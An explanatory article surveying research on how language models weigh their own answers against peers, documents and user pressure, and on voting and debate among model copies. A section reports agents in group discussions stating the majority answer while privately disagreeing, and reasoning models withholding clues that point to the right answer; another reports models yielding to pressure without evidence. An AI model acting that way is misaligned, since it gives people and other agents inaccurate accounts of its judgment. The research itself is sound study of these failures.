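Each one-point gain in resistance therefore came with a loss of about two points in receptivity. The researchers found similar lines on GPQA and SimpleQA, and for almost every model individually. Anchored Reconsideration also lies on the line, although they wrote it to avoid a fixed bias towards either side.

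Whether the exchange is worth making depends on who is usually right. Take only the disputes in which either the model or its unanimous peers are right, and let q be the share in which it is the model. Reflection pays off if

7.9q > 15.3(1 − q), so q > 0.66

A model should get that instruction only if it is right in about two thirds of its disagreements with a unanimous group. That may be true of a strong model among weak ones, but it is unlikely when the models are equally capable.

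Hussain and Nielbo explain the line by saying that the model has only its own answer and its peers' to go on, so an instruction can shift the balance between them but can't make the model selective. This is nearly right, but the models are already somewhat selective. If a model kept its answer in a fixed share of disputes, regardless of who was right, its resistance and receptivity would add up to about 100. Without any remedy, the total on MMLU is 134.5, so the models keep right answers more often than wrong ones, presumably because they are more confident in them. The quick remedies don't make the models more selective, and all five make them slightly less so on MMLU.

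### Where reasoning first helps

Reasoning first was the only remedy that raised both rates on MMLU, but the average gains were small enough to be due to chance. The gains were much clearer when Hussain and Nielbo separated the 20 subjects in which a model can usually work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, from the 37 that mostly test recall.

| Questions | Resistance, before → after | Receptivity, before → after |
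|---|---|---|
| MMLU, answer can be worked out | 70.7 → 77.9 | 62.9 → 72.5 |
| MMLU, recall | 76.3 → 77.1 | 57.9 → 56.7 |
| GPQA | 41.1 → 45.8 | 70.0 → 60.0 |
| SimpleQA | 17.8 → 23.7 | 94.3 → 86.9 |

A model that works through an algebra problem gains evidence independent of the group. If the derivation is sound, it supports whichever answer was right, the model's or its peers'. A model can't derive the year of an obscure treaty, so on recall questions the instruction to work through the problem had little effect or acted like any other encouragement to hold firm. GPQA answers can be derived, but these models seldom complete the derivation, so they usually gain no evidence from trying.

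Hussain and Nielbo drew the line between the two kinds of subject after they had noticed the pattern, so their result calls for some caution. But a rater who had only their written criterion classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way, and when the researchers split the subject list in half, the difference appeared in both halves. The experiment also needs repeating on newer models, because the tested models mostly ran with their reasoning modes switched off, and today's strongest models reason before they answer.

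The result supports neither always deferring nor never changing an answer. Always deferring gives a receptivity of 100 and a resistance of 0, and never changing an answer gives the reverse. Both total 100, well below what the models managed unaided. The conciliationists and steadfasters of the last section didn't recommend anything so crude, but an instruction such as "be independent" comes close to telling a model never to change its answer. Mira does better to ask for the bill and add it up again. If there is no bill, she has to rely on what she knows about Tom's record and her own.

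### Documents against memory

Researchers studied conflicts between a model's own answer and a document several years before they studied conflicts with peers, and the early results looked contradictory. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one and found that, about 47% of the time, models kept the answer they had learned instead of the one in the passage. In 2023 Xie and colleagues wrote fluent passages arguing for the wrong answer, and models followed the passages about 96% of the time.

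*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares the two figures and argues that swapping a name leaves a passage that no longer quite makes sense, which makes the model less likely to rely on it. This is plausible, but the paper's experiments did not vary how coherent the documents were, and the models had also changed a great deal in two years.

He did test which answers are active in the prompt. He asked five models 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film, and with each question showed them a sentence containing a wrong answer. In one version, the model saw only the sentence and the question. In another, it had given its own answer earlier in the conversation. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, he instructed the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table gives the share of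 replies that followed the sentence.

| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer, obscure subjects | After its own answer, famous subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 43% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 54% | 51% |

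The difference between obscure and famous subjects makes sense, because a model has better grounds for its answer about a famous film. In the peer experiment, too, models conformed less on subjects they knew well. The last column shows that Gemini can defend an answer but defers unless told otherwise. DeepSeek's figures in the middle columns are low partly because it gave neither answer in a quarter of its replies.

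Jeripity Venkata stresses that the model has to have given the answer itself. GPT-5.5 followed the contradicting sentence 84% of the time when its answer appeared as its own turn in the conversation, and 98% of the time when the prompt only reminded it of what it had said. He attributes the difference to the structure of the conversation alone. But only the version with the answer as its own turn introduced the sentence with "New source disagrees", so part of the difference may come from pointing out the conflict.

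In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) attribute the opposed findings to differences in the tasks. They first established which side of a contentious question a model takes, then tested the same conflict in several tasks. A passage that contradicted the model made little difference when the model only had to copy a sentence from it. When the models had to answer from the passage alone, all six did worse if it contradicted them. When GPT-5.2 had to ignore the passage and answer from memory, it scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with it, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one.

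The last figure is hard to reconcile with the 6% of replies in which GPT-5.5 followed a wrong sentence after a similar instruction. The two results come from different models and different kinds of conflict. Sun and colleagues used real passages on questions with more than one defensible answer, whereas the question of who directed a film has one correct answer. A well-argued passage on an open question may be a good reason to change one's mind, and GPT-5.2 lost marks for doing so only because the instructions told it not to. Jeripity Venkata's prompt also warned that the document might be wrong.

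Sun and colleagues found that a model's memory also causes errors when it marks another model's work. In one example, a passage recommended motor oil for toothache. The model being marked only had to report what the passage recommended, and it did so accurately, but GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. In a sample of 50 answers, GPT-4o agreed with human markers less often than the human markers agreed with each other.

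Neither account implies that a model has a fixed balance between context and memory, and *Memory vs. Context?* gives another reason to doubt that it does. It repeats an older experiment on 31 models with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital. Changing only the question's wording changed some models' reliance on memory by 80 percentage points or more. Additional training after the main training run made the Qwen3 models rely on memory less on average and one version of Ministral-3 rely on it more. A figure such as 47% or 96% therefore describes a particular combination of model, prompt and kind of document.

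### Why no fixed rule is best

Developers have nevertheless built many methods that settle the matter in advance, by telling a system to follow the document or to trust its memory. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that no such rule can be right everywhere. They score an answer +1 if it is right, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if the system declines to answer. If a share π of the documents is right, the average score of any fixed rule is

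score = π × (score on right documents) + (1 − π) × (score on wrong documents)

which is a straight line in π. Suppose a model's memory is right 60% of the time, whatever the documents are like.

| Share of documents that are right | Always follow the document | Always follow memory |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| 60% | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 90% | +0.8 | +0.2 |

Someone who knows π can follow memory when π is below 60% and the document when it is above, and will never do worse than by always following one or the other. Plotted against π, the best achievable score is a curve that bends upwards. The score of a fixed rule is a straight line, so it can match the best score at some values of π but not at all of them.

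The argument is sound, but it is easy to read too much into it. Its definition of a fixed rule includes anything that ignores π, even a careful reader who checks dates and origins. If those checks always revealed which source was right, the reader's line would be flat at +1 and π would not matter. Knowing how reliable the documents are in general helps most when nothing in a particular document settles the question.

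One existing method, AdaCAD, automatically gives a document more weight the more it changes the model's predicted next word. Pham and Tran show that this fails when the document is wrong, because the size of the change doesn't show whether the model or the document is wrong. In their test with wrong documents, AdaCAD's average weight was 0.375 when Llama 3.1 8B knew the answer and 0.367 when it did not. On 267 questions that Llama could answer unaided, a wrong document led to a wrong answer 70% of the time with AdaCAD and 20% without it. However, AdaCAD had the best score of any method when the documents were right.

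Their own system first asks the model several times what it knows about the question, on the principle that it will repeat what it knows and vary what it guesses. A small trained program estimates how likely each candidate answer is to be right. The user then states π, and the system adjusts the odds of any answer that comes from the document:

new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

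where π₀ is the share of right documents in training, 25%. Suppose the program gives the document's answer a 60% chance, odds of 1.5. If the user says that 75% of the documents are right, the odds become 1.5 × 3 / (1/3) = 13.5, or 93%. If the user says 10%, they fall to 0.5, or 33%, and the system drops that answer. It commits only to answers above 50%.

Pham and Tran tested this on GRACE, a benchmark they built that presents each question with correct facts, with a key fact missing, with a wrong fact, and with both the right and the wrong one. With Qwen3.5-35B, the system beat the best existing method by 21 to 26 points whenever at most half the documents were right, on a scale from −100 (every answer wrong) to 100 (every answer right). This lead disappeared as the documents became reliable. They gave their system the true value of π, but they gave the existing methods much the same advantage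 by comparing it with whichever one did best at that value.

Results elsewhere were mixed. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contain an alteration, the system with Llama beat most rivals but lost to a method that ignores documents and often declines to answer. The system was also badly overconfident there, giving an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time. On questions about housing law, where the model's own answers were mostly wrong, the system did worse than simply reading the document. It also requires users to know roughly how trustworthy the documents are. A company searching its own manuals might know this, but someone searching the web would have to guess.

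### Evidence or mere pressure

A user's objection to an answer raises the same problem more sharply, because it may be information or only insistence. In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) separated the two by keeping the objection the same and changing the prompt's description of the user's reliability. Each puzzle had two possible answers and a set of clues of stated strength, so they could calculate exactly how confident a model should be before and after the objection.

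| What the model meets after its first answer | Qwen2.5 7B changes its answer | Qwen2.5 3B changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence for the other answer | 98% | 92% |
| A reliable user who disagrees | 60% | 92% |
| A user no better than chance who disagrees | 54% | 92% |
| Pressure with no evidence | 77% | 91% |
| A change of style or of the user's prestige | 0% | 0% |

A user whose answers are no better than chance provides no information, so the third row should be zero. The 7B model barely distinguished that user from a reliable one, and the 3B model did not distinguish them at all. Both resemble the two small models that moved strongly towards hints from a predictor with chance accuracy.

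Yang and Yeung then trained the 7B model only to resist pressure. Afterwards it resisted every time, even when the pressure was worded in new ways, but it accepted real evidence only 1% of the time, down from 88%. The peer experiment showed a milder form of the same trade-off. Measuring only resistance would have made the training look completely successful.

Their alternative runs the model a second time on a copy of the prompt that keeps the evidence but removes the pressure, then copies part of the model's late-stage internal activity from that run into the original one. The model then resisted pressure and accepted evidence in essentially every case. The resistance is almost guaranteed, since the method copies the state of a model that met no pressure, and Yang and Yeung present the method as an upper limit on what is possible. Someone still has to decide which parts of the prompt are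 pressure. That is easy in a puzzle with labelled parts, but in an ordinary conversation a user's insistence may be the only sign that the user knows something. A version that needs no second prompt resisted pressure 73% of the time and accepted evidence 97% of the time.

### When agents keep their dissent to themselves

In a group discussion each model is also one of the peers that the others are listening to. If a model that disagrees repeats the majority's answer, the majority looks larger than it is. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, work out when this prevents a group from recovering after most of its members start out wrong. Their model of a discussion uses three rates:

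- c, how often an agent that disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- a, how often an agent that does so also adopts that answer privately.
- γ, how often agents that meet open dissent move to the right answer, minus how often they move to the wrong one.

When few members hold the right answer, each round multiplies their number by about

1 − c × a + (1 − c) × γ

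They gain ground only if c is below a critical value:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, c* is about 0.55. If agents withhold their dissent 30% of the time, the right minority grows by 27% a round. If they withhold it 70% of the time, the minority shrinks by 17% a round and eventually disappears.

Mansuri and colleagues compared this with discussions among agents running on nine language models. Each agent had some of the clues, and only the combined clues identified the right answer. To measure withholding, they asked each agent for its answer again and promised to show it to nobody. They acknowledge that this private answer may not be a belief in any deeper sense. The further a group's withholding rate was above its critical value, the less discussion improved accuracy. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. The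 pattern also appeared on two of three outside benchmarks. Forcing agents to repeat the majority's answer every time almost eliminated the benefit of discussion, which is good evidence that withholding reduces that benefit.

Their formula underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong start. The unexpected recoveries happened when a hidden clue reached the group, which the formula leaves out because it tracks only whether each answer is right or wrong. It describes a group that counts opinions, so it misses the improvement real groups get when their members exchange reasons.

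Switching reasoning off made discussion more useful, while reasoning first improved both resistance and receptivity on algebra questions. These results are compatible because an algebra question contains everything needed to answer it, whereas an agent with two clues out of six can reason perfectly and still reach the wrong answer. The reasoning models also tended to share the clues that supported their own answer and withhold those that pointed to the right one. The much weaker GPT-4o mini shared more of the decisive clues and gained more from discussion.

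### Whether copies can be peers

Many systems run several copies of one model and have them vote or debate. Copies that read the same prompt are ideal epistemic peers by the usual definition, because they have the same evidence and exactly the same ability. But the restaurant calculation also assumed that Mira's and Tom's errors were independent, and the errors of copies are strongly correlated.

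Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how badly on questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models. If the errors of N answers have a correlation of ρ, the answers are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Across questions, the errors of two copies had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty copies were worth 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) ≈ 1.1 independent estimates. Averaging them reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. Thirty answers from different models, with a correlation of 0.591, were worth about 1.65. On any one question the copies' answers did vary independently, but they varied around the same mistake. All 15 models, for instance, pulled their estimates towards about a million, overestimating small quantities and underestimating large ones.

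Three rounds of debate among copies of a model reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but left their shared mistake unchanged. A user who read the final round might take the near-unanimity as confirmation that the answer was correct.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) shows that as more copies of a model vote, the result settles on the answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, adding votes makes the error more likely. Letting copies read each other's answers and revise their own raised accuracy on school mathematics by 26.5 points with one peer and by 26.6 points with 29 peers, so most of the gain probably came from a second attempt at the problem.

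Different models provide a better check than copies of the same model, but the improvement is limited. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models fail together partly because some questions are hard for all of them. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested copies of a model on judging a teammate in the card game Hanabi, and estimated that shared difficulty alone would make the copies fail together 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as independent judges.

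It does not follow that a model should ignore its copies. Suppose a model always gets 85% of two-option questions right and always gets 5% wrong, and on the other 10% it is right half the time. It is right 90% of the time overall. Two copies can disagree only on the uncertain questions, so

P(right, given that they disagree) = 0.5

P(right, given that they agree) = (0.85 + 0.10 × 0.25) / 0.95 ≈ 0.92

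If a copy of the model disagrees with it, the model's confidence should fall from 90% to 50%, as a conciliationist would advise. Agreement should raise it only to 92%, whereas two independent judges, each 90% accurate, would be right about 99% of the time when they agreed. A copy's disagreement is therefore much more informative than its agreement.

Copies of the same model can add information if they have read different things. In the clue-sharing experiment, agents could correct one another even when they all ran on the same model, because each had information the others lacked. A model should give weight to whatever a copy found by opening another document or running a calculation, but it should treat matching answers from four copies that have read only the question as little more evidence than one answer.
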